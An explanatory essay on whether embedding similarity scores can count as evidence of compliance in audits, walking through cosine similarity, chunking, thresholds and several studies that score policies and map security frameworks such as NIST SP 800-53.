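# Embedding similarity scores as evidence in AI audits and compliance

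## What an embedding similarity score is and where auditors use it

An embedding similarity score measures how close two pieces of text are after a trained model has turned each into a list of numbers. Search engines use these scores to find pages that match a query in meaning even when the wording differs. Auditors and compliance teams now use tools that compare a company's written policy, or an incident report, with the text of a rule. The output may be a percentage of requirements "covered". People disagree about whether that percentage is evidence that anyone has met a requirement.

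Most of these requirements are controls. *Comparing and Contrasting Security Standards Using Large Language Models* (Ren, 2025) defines a control as a measure that modifies or maintains risk. A lock on the server-room door is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve every payment. Standards bodies publish long catalogues of controls. One of the most influential is Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began in 2005 with 163 controls and by its fifth revision had 298, sorted into 20 families.

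One control will serve as the example throughout. A company uses an AI model to sort job applications, and a standard requires the following: every quarter, the system's owner must review who and what has access to the model, and remove any rights that are no longer needed. The case is close to real guidance. NIST (2026) uses the screening of job candidates as a test case in its draft on applying SP 800-53 to AI systems. The draft asks organisations to grant the minimum access rights to "users, services, models, and pipelines", so a review that looked only at employees would miss part of the job. (Anyone searching for the project should know that it has changed its name. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* is the same project, renamed in October 2026 after an executive order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the vocabulary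 of US agencies.)

The SP 800-53 control closest to the example is AC-2, Account Management. Its discussion text, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*, covers shared, emergency, temporary and service accounts and calls for extra scrutiny of administrator privileges. NIST lets each organisation set many details, such as how often something must happen. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025), for instance, combines the NIST controls with the department's own values. "Every quarter" is one such value, and a policy can easily omit it.

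### From text to numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and an embedding model is a model trained to produce such lists. The list has the same length whether the text is a phrase or a page. The model behind *Policy Central* (2026), a system that searches police policies for conflicting rules, produces 1,024 numbers per text. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and they also give a direction from the origin. A single coordinate rarely has a meaning that a person can interpret. The useful information is in the positions of texts relative to one another. Those positions are comparable only within one model, because different models give different numbers for the same text.

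Embedding similarity is attractive for compliance work because organisations describe the same practice in different words. Drata's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), a compliance-software vendor's account of its own tool, gives the example of one company's "data encryption policy" and another's "cryptographic protection standards". Older tools used word statistics, including one described in *SMSI* (2026) that suggested relevant SP 800-53 families. Word counts alone give such a tool no basis for connecting Drata's two phrases, which have no words in common. An embedding model can place them close together because of how it was trained.

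The usual method is contrastive training. The builders collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each question they also supply texts that do not belong. Training then adjusts the model, over a very large number of examples, so that the embeddings of paired texts move closer and the embeddings of unpaired texts move apart. The quantity that training tries to make small is a loss called InfoNCE, which *GRACE* (2025) writes out for a query $q$, a matching document $d^+$ and a set of non-matching documents $d^-$:

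$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q, d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(q, d^+)/\tau) + \sum_{d^-} \exp(\text{sim}(q, d^-)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences between similarities. The fraction is the right document's share of the total. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the matching document has a similarity of 0.8 to the query, and two non-matching documents have 0.6 and 0.3. The fraction is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the first non-matching document also rises to 0.8, the fraction falls to about one half and the loss rises to 0.70, so the next adjustment to the model lowers that document's similarity to the query. The loss falls as the right text's similarity rises relative to that of the wrong ones, and no term in it gives a value such as 0.8 a fixed meaning.

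Builders commonly draw the wrong texts from the other pairs in the same training batch, which requires almost no extra work. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that in a narrow field, some of these texts will actually be good matches. Builders also look for "hard negatives", texts that look like matches but aren't. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a recent three-stage recipe: broad training on pairs, then training for search with hard negatives, then training on a mixture of search, classification, clustering and similarity tasks.

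An embedding model's builders decide what counts as a pair, so closeness in the finished embedding space reflects whatever relation they used to make the pairs. *Financial Risk Relation Identification through Dual-view Adaptation* (2025), for example, pairs paragraphs from financial reports partly by chronology and partly by shared wording.

To compare two embeddings, a tool usually computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

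$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\| \, \|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. For example, if embeddings had only three numbers, the access-review control might be at (1, 2, 2) and a sentence from the company's policy at (2, 1, 2). The top is then 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the bottom is 9 and the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 27 degrees. If a sentence about the office car park were at (2, −2, 1), the top would be 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so its vector would be at a right angle to the control's and the similarity would be 0. Doubling the control's embedding to (2, 4, 4) would change neither similarity, because dividing by the lengths leaves only direction.

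Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, but scores often fall in only part of that range because models can crowd their embeddings into a few directions (a property called anisotropy). Unrelated texts may then score well above 0, so a score of 0.89 does not mean that two texts are 89 per cent similar.

### From a policy document to a coverage figure

A policy document may run to fifty pages and cover dozens of subjects. A single embedding would blend them all, so the first step is to cut the document into chunks, short passages that the model embeds separately. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, used 200-word chunks, each repeating the last 50 words of the one before. With this overlap, a sentence split by a chunk boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in the neighbouring chunk. Chunk sizes vary between tools. *An LLM-Based Agent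 for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) cuts laws and other instruments into 800-character chunks with a 150-character overlap.

The tool then embeds every chunk and every requirement with the same model and computes the cosine between each chunk and each requirement. Carvão and colleagues split 91 AI policies into 1,854 chunks and compared each one with 31 short definitions of topics such as workforce development and cybersecurity provisions, which produced 57,474 similarity scores.

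Reading 57,474 scores is impractical, so the tool has to reduce them. Max pooling gives each document the score of its best-matching chunk, which leaves 2,821 scores, one for each pair of policy and definition. The table below uses invented scores to show max pooling on a three-chunk policy from the recruitment company.

| Chunk of the policy | Control: review access every quarter | Control: test backups every year |
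|---|---|---|
| Passwords and signing in | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Who may use the screening model | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Storage and backup of applicants' data | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Highest score (max pooling) | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The last row shows why tools tend to avoid the alternative, averaging the scores. If a policy covers access well in one paragraph, every paragraph on another subject lowers its average. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026), which compares several ways of combining sentence scores, notes that most sentence pairs between two long documents are unrelated and lower the mean. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that max pooling has the opposite weakness, since a single passage can give the whole document a high score.

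A tool that has to give a yes-or-no result also needs a threshold, the score above which it treats two texts as matching. *Policy Central* uses 0.75. At that threshold, the invented policy matches the access-review control, with a score of 0.82, but not the backup control, with a score of 0.69. The policy matches one of the two controls, so the tool reports 50 per cent coverage. Some systems add a step after the threshold. *Policy Central* passes each matching pair to an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) instructed to read both texts and state how they relate.

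### Where auditors use the score

The first use is framework mapping, which means making a table that shows which requirements in one standard correspond to those in another. A company with an AI system may have to work with the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, all at once. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues for a single register in which each control is traceable to every framework it serves. Building one by hand is slow because there are so many controls to compare. Ren compared the fourth and fifth revisions of SP 800-53 by embedding every main control. Even these two versions of the same document, with 265 and 298 main controls, have 78,970 possible pairs.

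Embedding similarity is also used to score an organisation's own documents against a list of controls, as in the table above. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) scored the real policies of two organisations against 1,007 controls from SP 800-53.

Tools also match incidents to one another, to the AI system involved, or to the control that should have prevented the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Volunteers and staff cannot easily keep up with new reports by hand, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for linking each new report to incidents already recorded. *RiskNet* (2026) uses cosine similarity to find news stories that may describe the same event.

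### What an audit can claim

An auditor who looks at the recruitment company's access reviews and says "covered" might be making any of five claims, which can be ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. The text shares the control's subject. The policy contains a sentence such as "We manage access to the screening model with care."
2. The text states the requirement. The policy names the system's owner as the reviewer, sets the interval at three months, and requires the removal of rights that are no longer needed.
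3. The control is well designed. If people followed the policy, it would work: the reviewer receives a complete list, including service accounts and data pipelines, and has the authority to revoke access.
4. The company has put the control in place. Someone holds the job of reviewer, the list exists, and the first review has happened.
5. The control operates effectively. Over the year there were four reviews, on time, and the accounts marked for removal really lost their access.

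Saha and Shukla use almost the same example to separate the bottom two rungs. If a policy calls for periodic access reviews without specifying who conducts them or how often, the passage is relevant to the control but not sufficient for it. They use "documented policy coverage" for what the written policies state, and distinguish it from whether a control works in practice.

The upper rungs come from established audit practice. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing those companies' financial-reporting controls. Under this standard, auditors test a control's design by asking whether it would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. They test operating effectiveness separately, by asking whether the control runs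 as designed and whether the person performing it has that competence and authority. For both tests, auditors question staff, watch the work and inspect documents. For operating effectiveness, the standard adds re-performance of the control, which here would mean taking one quarter's access list and repeating the review. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors similarly determine whether security and privacy controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

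A company can meet a higher rung without meeting every rung below it. Saha and Shukla point out that a practice can exist without adequate documentation. For example, the recruitment company's engineers might review access every quarter out of habit, with no policy requiring it. The company would then be doing the reviews but failing the second rung.

A similarity score is computed only from two texts, and people disagree about how much it can show an auditor. Some treat it as a measure of alignment: a policy whose text is close enough to a standard's is, to that degree, in line with the standard, and the score can count as evidence of this. Others use the score to find the few passages worth reading, and a reviewer decides what they prove. The most sceptical view is that a high score shows only that the two texts share a subject.

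## The view that the score measures alignment with a standard

In the strongest version of this view, a similarity score measures alignment with a standard much as a thermometer measures temperature. Few builders of these tools would make the claim so bluntly, but a dashboard that shows "50 per cent covered" depends on something like it, and there are decent reasons to want it to be true.

The best argument for this view is that the scores are repeatable. Two experienced reviewers may disagree about whether "periodic" access reviews are close enough to quarterly ones, and one reviewer may give different answers on different days. An embedding model whose internal settings stay fixed gives the same text the same numbers every time. Smimite emphasizes this in *AI-Assisted mapping generation*, which describes a tool built for CISO Assistant, open-source compliance software from the French company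 intuitem. Smimite writes that experts who compare standards by hand interpret the same relationship differently, overlook links that aren't obvious, and tire over long sessions.

Embedding scores are also faster to produce at scale. Two standards with 100 requirements each have 10,000 possible pairs, which Smimite estimates would take an expert 300 to 500 hours at two or three minutes a pair. An embedding model has to process only the 200 texts, and a laptop can then compute the 10,000 cosines almost instantly. An LLM judge has to process the two texts of a pair together, so it would have to go through all 10,000 pairs.

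A team can also publish everything that went into a score, including the model, the chunk size and the wording of each definition. Anyone who objects to one of these choices can change it and rerun the calculation, which is hard to do with a reviewer's professional judgement.

A repeatable score can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads four kilos heavy every morning. Repeatability is useful because a steady error is easier to find and correct than an erratic one, but someone still has to check the score against what it ought to measure. Carvão and colleagues tried to do that for AI legislation and published enough detail for readers to check their work.

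### An instrument for scoring AI laws

The instrument scores laws, bills, executive orders and a few standards, not companies. A compliance officer could use it to follow successive drafts of a bill and see which subjects the drafters emphasise, but the results would describe only the bill. The recruitment company could learn that a new law has a lot to do with testing, but not whether its own testing is adequate. One industry expert who answered the team's survey thought the tool would be more helpful in public policy than in corporate governance, which differs between companies and industries.

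Carvão and colleagues began with five goals that an AI policy might serve: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They divided each goal into six or seven items, 31 in all, and gave each item a definition and a weight. Under safety and security, for example, testing and evaluation has 25 per cent of the weight, incident reporting 15 per cent and whistleblower protection 10 per cent. Twenty-four experts discussed the scheme in interviews of about half an hour. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the team adjusted them using the experts' general comments and its own text analysis.

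With the experts' help, the team also chose the 91 policies as good examples of each goal. They range from the Sherman Act of 1890, the first US federal antitrust law, to the EU's AI Act.

The software removes common legal filler words, then scores the text in the usual way, using chunks, cosines and max pooling. The team chose chunks of a fixed length because the bills' sections vary so much in size. A weighted average then turns the line scores into one score per goal. The embedding model is KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B-2511, from the Chinese company Tencent, which in January 2026 led the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a widely used set of tests for such models.

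Take the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large online platforms. On a scale where 100 stands for a cosine of 1, its antitrust lines score between 46.04, for merger scrutiny, and 56.29, for interoperability. With each line's weight in front of its score, the calculation is:

$$0.30(50.90) + 0.20(46.04) + 0.20(46.76) + 0.15(56.29) + 0.10(54.04) + 0.05(52.55) \approx 50.31$$

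The DMA's other four scores range from 39.24 for industrial policy to 46.00 for civil and human rights, so its antitrust score is the highest, as one would hope.

The team published the line scores, so readers can test how much the weights matter. New York's RAISE Act, one of the 20 safety policies, scores 53.28 on safety and 53.12 on civil and human rights. Moving five percentage points of weight from the cybersecurity line to the line on third-party audits lowers the safety score to 52.73, below the civil rights score. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect contested judgements and invite users to substitute their own.

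### How well the checks hold up

Most scores for individual lines fall between 40 and 65. Carvão and colleagues attribute the lack of extreme scores to AI policies sharing a vocabulary and pursuing several goals at once, so that few score near zero on any line and few belong wholly to one. They conclude that the pattern supports the rubric's construct validity, meaning that the lines capture what they are meant to capture. They also concede that embedding models can compress scores into a narrow range, so part of the pattern may come from the model.

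That concession weakens the argument more than the team acknowledges, because if compression alone could produce such a band, finding the band is poor evidence that the lines are valid. The team hoped to limit the problem by choosing the top model on MTEB, but a model can rank texts well while squeezing all its scores together. The lowest score for any of the 91 policies on any goal is 29.16, given to a plan to restore American semiconductor manufacturing for its similarity to the safety goal.

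Antitrust scores can mislead when compared between laws. Colorado's AI Act, which deals mainly with discrimination by automated decision systems, scores 53.83 on antitrust, higher than the DMA (50.31) and the Sherman Act (41.15), though it is clearly not the most concerned with monopolies of the three. The most likely explanation is that the antitrust definitions describe competition in AI markets, and the Colorado law is entirely about AI, while the Sherman Act predates computers. The scores are probably more reliable for ranking the five goals within a single document, because AI vocabulary in the document should raise all five.

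The team's main check tests exactly that kind of ranking. For each policy, they asked whether the highest score fell on the goal they had assigned to it. They report that it did for 73 of the 91, slightly more than 80 per cent. Their own table of scores supports a lower count of 69, or 76 per cent:

| Assigned goal | Policies | Highest score on the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 10 | 10 |
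| Industrial policy | 28 | 22 |
| National security | 19 | 16 |
| Civil and human rights | 14 | 12 |
| Safety and security | 20 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 69 |

Guessing at random among five goals would get about 18 right, so either count is well above chance. But the result is partly circular, because the team had refined the definitions using topics it found in these same 91 policies. Carvão and colleagues cite agreement with two other methods as further support. One counts distinctive words, such as "export" and "country" in the national security policies. The other, BERTopic, sorts text into themes, but it also starts from embeddings, so its agreement is less independent than it looks.

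California's SB 53 appears twice in the list, once as industrial policy and once as safety. The first entry scores 52.35 on industrial policy and 43.87 on safety, while the second scores 49.34 and 55.28, so the law counts as a success both times, under different goals. A deterministic method gives the same text the same scores, so the entries presumably come from different versions or portions of the law, unless someone made a mistake compiling the table. Either way, getting a repeatable answer also requires someone to control which file goes in. An auditor who scores a company's policies would face the same problem with old drafts and partial copies.

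The instrument performs poorly on the safety group. Carvão and colleagues report that the group's 20 policies average 54.7 on national security and only 53.3 on safety (their table gives 54.6 and 52.7). They attribute this to a real overlap between the two goals. Critical infrastructure protection and cyber defence, which together make up 35 per cent of the national security goal's weight, both largely overlap with safety's cybersecurity line, so a law that protects AI systems from attack serves both goals.

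The individual scores partly support this. Seven of the eleven safety policies that missed are passages from the US government's AI Action Plan, on subjects such as biosecurity and high-security data centres. All seven scored highest on national security, which fits their subjects, so perhaps the team's labels were wrong and the scores were right. But this explanation is too easy to give. The experts disagreed about whether overlap between the goals was a weakness or a strength, and if every overlap in the scores is taken to reflect a real one, no pattern of scores could count as evidence against the instrument.

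A fairer test needs policies that weren't used to write the definitions. The team ran the instrument on 883 American documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. The vast majority had not been used to develop the instrument. The team then compared the results with those of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three methods produced similar totals for antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. They differed mainly in how they divided documents between safety and national security.

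Similar totals are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two methods could each file 200 documents under civil rights without agreeing on any of them. AGORA's thematic tags, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* attributes to analysts and annotators, offer a way to check the classification of individual documents. Of the 78 tags, 29 correspond to one of the five goals. Carvão and colleagues spot-checked their classifications against the tags by hand but give no accuracy figure.

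Carvão and colleagues compared the instrument with six commercial language models on only five documents. They prompted each model to score every line from 0, for a subject that the law does not address, to 100, for a central subject with enforceable requirements. The six models and the instrument ranked the same goal first on all five documents, but they differed in how they scored the rest. For the DMA, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the instrument gave 50.31 and 39.24. Carvão and colleagues argue that the commercial models identify the main subject and give little weight to everything else, while the instrument registers secondary provisions on matters such as data access.

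This is partly right, though Gemini also gave the DMA 53.75 for civil and human rights, which is not flat. The larger problem is that the scales differ. A language model's zero is defined to mean that the law does not address the subject, but no embedding score has that meaning. An embedding score of 39 might reflect real secondary provisions, or it might be roughly what any technology law would get. The Colorado law suggests that the second explanation is sometimes correct, because all six language models gave it zero for antitrust. The team does not claim that its instrument is superior, and the tool's public prototype uses commercial language models for scoring.

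The most important caveat for auditors is in the description of the method, where Carvão and colleagues write that the scores measure "semantic topical presence rather than legal operative force". The scores do not distinguish a clause that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption. A law that requires safety testing and a law that excuses small developers from it could both score well on the testing line. So "alignment", as the team uses the word, amounts to a shared subject, which is the weakest of the five claims an auditor might make. Several of the experts also worried that even an accurate reading of a statute reveals little about its effects, which depend on funding and enforcement, and one wanted to add an enforcement line to every goal.

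The score comes closer to a true measurement when the claim is about text. Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* describes a study that looked for similarities across state bills to trace how far possible model legislation had spread. If the question is whether legislators in one state borrowed from another state's bill, the wording of the two bills is the evidence, so little inference is needed.

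### Mapping one standard onto another

Similarity scores seem better suited to framework mapping, where both texts are requirements and the question is only whether they require the same thing. According to intuitem's *Understand mapping*, a CISO Assistant user who has finished an audit under one framework can use a mapping to project the audit's content onto another. But if the mapping is wrong, the user may carry over a result that the second framework does not support.

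The embedding-based mapper that Smimite describes reads every requirement in the two frameworks and adds the headings above each one, because "maintain an inventory" is ambiguous until the reader knows that it comes under asset management and concerns hardware. The mapper then embeds all the requirements, by default with a small open model that produces 768 numbers per text, and computes the cosine for every pair. It labels pairs that score 0.85 or more "equal" and pairs from 0.50 up to 0.85 "intersect", which means that the requirements overlap without being equivalent. It records no relationship for pairs below 0.50.

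Speed was a large part of the embedding mapper's appeal. Smimite first tried language models running on a local computer, which took about 30 hours for a realistic pair of frameworks even on a recent Mac. Some runs lasted more than three days, and a longer run did not reliably produce a better mapping. The embedding mapper usually finishes in seconds or minutes. Its output is also identical from run to run, which Smimite calls invaluable for production systems because it makes audits reproducible. Smimite gives no figures for how often the mapper's labels agree with an expert's.

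Smimite also admits that tuning the thresholds is "somewhat arbitrary". The article recommends a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 for compliance mapping, where the user must be certain, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for a general look at coverage. A pair that scores 0.75 could therefore pass as a compliance match while the mapper labels it "intersect". It is sensible to adjust a threshold according to how serious a mistake would be, but the label "equal" then depends on someone's tolerance for error as well as on the relationship between two texts. The same threshold may also mean something different with another embedding model.

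A single cosine score, however high, also cannot show which of two requirements is broader, because the cosine of the angle between two embeddings is the same whichever text comes first. Better tuning would not change this, since it follows from the formula. Yet meeting one requirement often means meeting another, but not the reverse. Suppose one standard requires a quarterly access review, and another requires a quarterly access review with a written report to the board. A company that meets the second also meets the first, but a company that passes an audit under the first may never have written a report.

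The developers at intuitem have since built *Mapping Builder*, a set of instructions for Anthropic's Claude that doesn't use embeddings. Claude reads the requirements and chooses among four labels. Two of them, "subset" and "superset", show which requirement is broader. "Equal" applies only to requirements that are "interchangeable for audit", a much stricter test than a cosine of 0.85. The instructions warn that embedding models "systematically over-match on shared jargon", so Claude first compares section headings to decide which requirements to consider together. The developers still send users to a local program when a framework has more than 500 requirements or when separate runs must give the same result.

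Smimite recommends having an expert review even the embedding mapper's labels. In the recommended workflow, embeddings find candidate pairs quickly and a language model examines the interesting ones. The results then go into a spreadsheet with the two requirements side by side, which the expert uses to decide.

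## The view that the score should only find text for a reviewer to judge

Smimite's recommended workflow, in which embeddings find candidates and an expert decides, is an example of the second view. The score only determines what someone reads first. Suppose the recruitment company's policies are split into 300 chunks. A tool ranks them by their similarity to the access-review control and shows the auditor the top five. The auditor, or an LLM judge whose work the auditor checks, then decides what those five passages establish, and the 0.82 score isn't recorded as a finding.

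This use requires much less of an embedding model, because the useful passages only have to rank above the useless ones. Contrastive training rewards that kind of ordering. It doesn't matter whether 0.82 means "equal" or "intersect", or whether all the model's scores fall between 0.4 and 0.65.

Ding and Lindén (2025), in *An NLP-based System for Automated Compliance Analysis and Requirement Classification*, built a pipeline of this kind with the engine maker Volvo Penta. The company's engineers have to search hundreds of regulations and standards for the handful of clauses that constrain a particular product. The pipeline uses keywords and embeddings to select candidate clauses, an LLM classifies them, and an engineer reviews the result. In interviews, Volvo Penta staff worried that the tool might miss a critical requirement and that checking its output might mean doing the work twice. Both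 worries are hard to relieve at once, because engineers can be certain that nothing is missing only if they read everything, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Relevant text and sufficient text

Saha and Shukla tested this division of labour on company policies with a system called PACE (Policy Assessment with Control Evidence). PACE splits the policies into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), embeds them with a small open model, and searches them using the text of each control as the query. An LLM then processes the retrieved chunks together and classifies the control as fully covered, partially covered or not covered. If the control is not fully covered, the LLM also lists what is missing and recommends a change to the policy.

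The two organisations in the study had 356 and 395 pages of policy. Two security researchers, with seven and four years' experience, independently labelled all 1,007 controls for each organisation. Their agreement was 0.76 for the first organisation and 0.71 for the second, measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of their disagreements were about whether coverage was full or partial. After they had settled these, the labels looked like this:

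| Experts' label | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully covered | 110 | 130 |
| Partially covered | 421 | 437 |
| Not covered | 476 | 440 |

In organisation A, the experts found relevant text for at least 531 controls, but full coverage for only 110. A tool that found relevant text without error and counted each of those controls as a match would report 53 per cent coverage, compared with the experts' 11 per cent for full coverage. For organisation B, the figures are 56 and 13 per cent.

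Saha and Shukla describe this gap as the difference between relevance and sufficiency. A passage can relate to a control without addressing all its important elements, as in their example of the vague access-review policy. The missing elements may be in another document. One policy might require the reviews while another makes the system's owner responsible for them, and the two could be sufficient together even though neither is sufficient alone. Max pooling misses this because no single chunk contains the whole answer.

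Partly relevant text also seems to mislead LLMs. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) examined answers that LLMs had written from retrieved legal passages, and traced the incorrect claims mostly to partially relevant passages rather than irrelevant ones. For example, a passage about "periodic" access reviews could easily mislead someone about access reviews, while a passage about the office car park is unlikely to.

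To learn which parts of PACE mattered, Saha and Shukla compared it with simpler procedures that used the same LLM. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (how often an assigned label is right) with recall (how often a case that deserves a label receives it).

| Procedure | F1, organisation A | F1, organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges without a retrieval step | 50.52% | 48.53% |
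| Retrieval of whole documents | 51.79% | 51.13% |
| Retrieval by shared words (BM25) | 55.95% | 54.28% |
| Retrieval by embeddings, everything judged in one step | 64.91% | 65.37% |
| Retrieval by embeddings, re-ranking, one-step judgement | 74.20% | 69.77% |
| PACE: retrieval by embeddings, judgement in stages | 88.54% | 82.31% |

Retrieval by embeddings adds 14 points for organisation A and 17 for organisation B over no retrieval. Judging in stages, where the LLM assigns the coverage label before it addresses gaps and recommendations, adds a further 24 and 17 points. The full procedure has a smaller lead, of 14 and 13 points, over the best alternative, which re-ranks the retrieved passages. Saha and Shukla suggest that a one-step judge is more likely to label a control fully covered when given a relevant passage. That is plausible, but they report errors by label only for the full procedure.

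The table can't show how much an LLM judge adds to a bare similarity score, because every row includes an LLM judge. No procedure in the study turned a cosine directly into a label. Better evidence of the judge's importance comes from a separate test, in which Saha and Shukla kept the retrieval and the prompts the same and changed only the LLM. For organisation A, F1 ranged from 32.49 per cent with a small DeepSeek model to 88.54 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Retrieval had put the same passages in front of each. (All eight LLMs date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better.)

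Experts also checked the passages retrieved for 200 controls per organisation. The top-ranked passage was relevant in 71.5 per cent of cases for organisation A and 68.5 per cent for organisation B. For the top three passages, the reported figures are 83.5 and 80 per cent. The study's formula defines these figures as the average share of passages that were relevant. If so, the second and third passages were relevant more often, on average, than the first, which would be strange for a search tool. Perhaps the experts counted the controls for which at least one of the three passages was relevant.

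Running PACE on all 1,007 controls took about four hours and cost $84.60 per organisation. Saha and Shukla did not measure whether it saves reviewers any time. They also warn that an overall F1 score doesn't show whether the system overrates or underrates policies more often. Labelling a complete policy partial wastes someone's time, while labelling a partial policy complete may lead the reviewer to stop looking, which they call false assurance.

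Even a label of "partial" depends on more than the retrieved text. An auditor who says that the recruitment company's policies never name a reviewer has to be confident that no other passage names one. A label of "fully covered" also depends on the other passages, since a commitment in the retrieved text might be withdrawn in one of them.

### What the reviewer never sees

*Policy Central* gives some figures on how often retrieval misses a passage that matters. Developers at the American organisation PolicingLab built the system to find related rules in one police department's roughly 84 policy documents. Two rules conflict if nobody could follow both, as when one requires two hours of annual refresher training and another requires four. They are redundant if the department could delete one without losing anything, and similar if a person revising one would need to read the other.

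The team tested the system on 302 pairs of passages, 175 of them unrelated. It separately measured how often a rule's partner appeared among the rule's ten nearest neighbours and how often an LLM judge, given both passages, chose the right label. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of the share of related pairs the whole system would catch.

| Relation | Pairs | Retrieval finds the partner | Judge is right, given the pair | Both steps (estimated) |
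|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 26 | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.418 |
| Redundancy | 57 | 0.846 | 0.789 | 0.668 |
| Similarity | 44 | 0.480 | 0.432 | 0.207 |
| All three | 127 | 0.663 | 0.654 | 0.457 |

Recall falls from 0.654 when the judge is given the pair to 0.457 when the system must find it. Retrieval does much worse on conflicts than on redundant pairs, where it does best. That is unsurprising, since 33 of the 57 redundant pairs are identical character for character.

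Some conflicting rules read alike. One rule in the library sets a 20-hour minimum where another sets 16, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. But another rule forbids narcotics officers from wearing their uniform off duty, while a rule elsewhere requires officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs. A reader sees the contradiction only by thinking of a narcotics officer who takes an extra-duty job and can't obey both. Neither rule is among the other's 20 nearest neighbours, because an embedding summarises what a passage is about, and one passage is mostly about a specialist unit while the other is mostly about paid outside work.

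PolicingLab tried word-based search, re-ranking, a larger number of neighbours and changes to the embeddings, but none of these helped. The overall estimate ranged only from 0.457 to 0.574 across eight LLM judges, and even a better judge can't assess pairs that the search fails to retrieve.

The recruitment company's access policy repeats the quarterly-review requirement almost word for word, but its procurement policy lets suppliers keep their logins for the life of the contract. If the score were used only to find text resembling the control, it would easily find the first passage and could easily miss the second, which never mentions reviews. The auditor would then read the first, correctly conclude that it states the requirement, and mark the control as covered, and nothing in the audit file would reveal the mistake.

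Text that supports a claim of compliance tends to resemble the control's wording, since the company often wrote it with the control in mind. Text that records exceptions or contradictions need not resemble it. If so, similarity search finds evidence for compliance more reliably than evidence against it, and careful review of the results doesn't correct the imbalance. An auditor can at least estimate how much evidence the tool missed by reading a random sample of the text it left out. PolicingLab tells departments to use the tool alongside their own review, because "a clean report is not evidence that a library is clean".

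The figures in *Policy Central* are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. The team could measure retrieval on only 14 of the conflicts and 13 of the redundant pairs, so the rates of 0.571 and 0.846 are 8 out of 14 and 11 out of 13. Multiplying the retrieval rate by the judgement rate assumes that pairs that are hard to find are as easy to judge as the rest. The estimate also ignores the live system's 0.75 threshold, which discards some of the neighbours that retrieval finds.

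The labels are a further weakness. Claude Haiku extracted claims from the policies, a program paired claims that shared terms, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the pairs, and a Claude Opus model challenged each label. People checked only the disputed labels, and they were not policing experts. If all the models made the same mistake about a rule, nobody would have noticed. The team also adjusted the system using the same 302 pairs on which it reports results. Because of how the program paired claims, every conflict in the test shares some wording, so retrieval may do worse in a real library.

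The trade is attractive because it is cheap. The department's library has nearly 20,000 sections, or roughly 190 million possible pairs. Embeddings cut these to 4,807 pairs above the threshold, and the LLM judged them all in under five minutes for $12.86. At the same price per pair, judging every possible pair would cost about half a million dollars. PolicingLab argues that finding about half of the related pairs for so little is worthwhile when the alternative is for someone to reread the whole library after every revision. This seems right for a department looking for rules to tidy up, but not for an auditor who has to state that no conflicting rule exists, because the missed pairs could include a conflict.

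A system can read everything for less than it costs to judge every pair. A second version of *Policy Central* does this without embeddings. A cheap LLM compares each section of one document with a list of the other document's requirements, and a stronger LLM examines whatever the first one flags. PolicingLab estimates that checking one document against the whole library this way would cost $40 to $80. This version caught 16 of the 26 conflicts (61.5%) but only 56.1% of the redundant pairs, and its overall recall was 47.2%. The cheap LLM wrongly dropped 31 of the 127 related pairs.

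An early run of the second version did far worse because three faults in the software that loaded the documents lost 67 of the 127 pairs before any model had read them. One fault made the parts of a split PDF overwrite each other. The team found the faults only by tracing each missed pair back through the system. Similar faults could affect any tool an auditor uses, however good its embeddings are.

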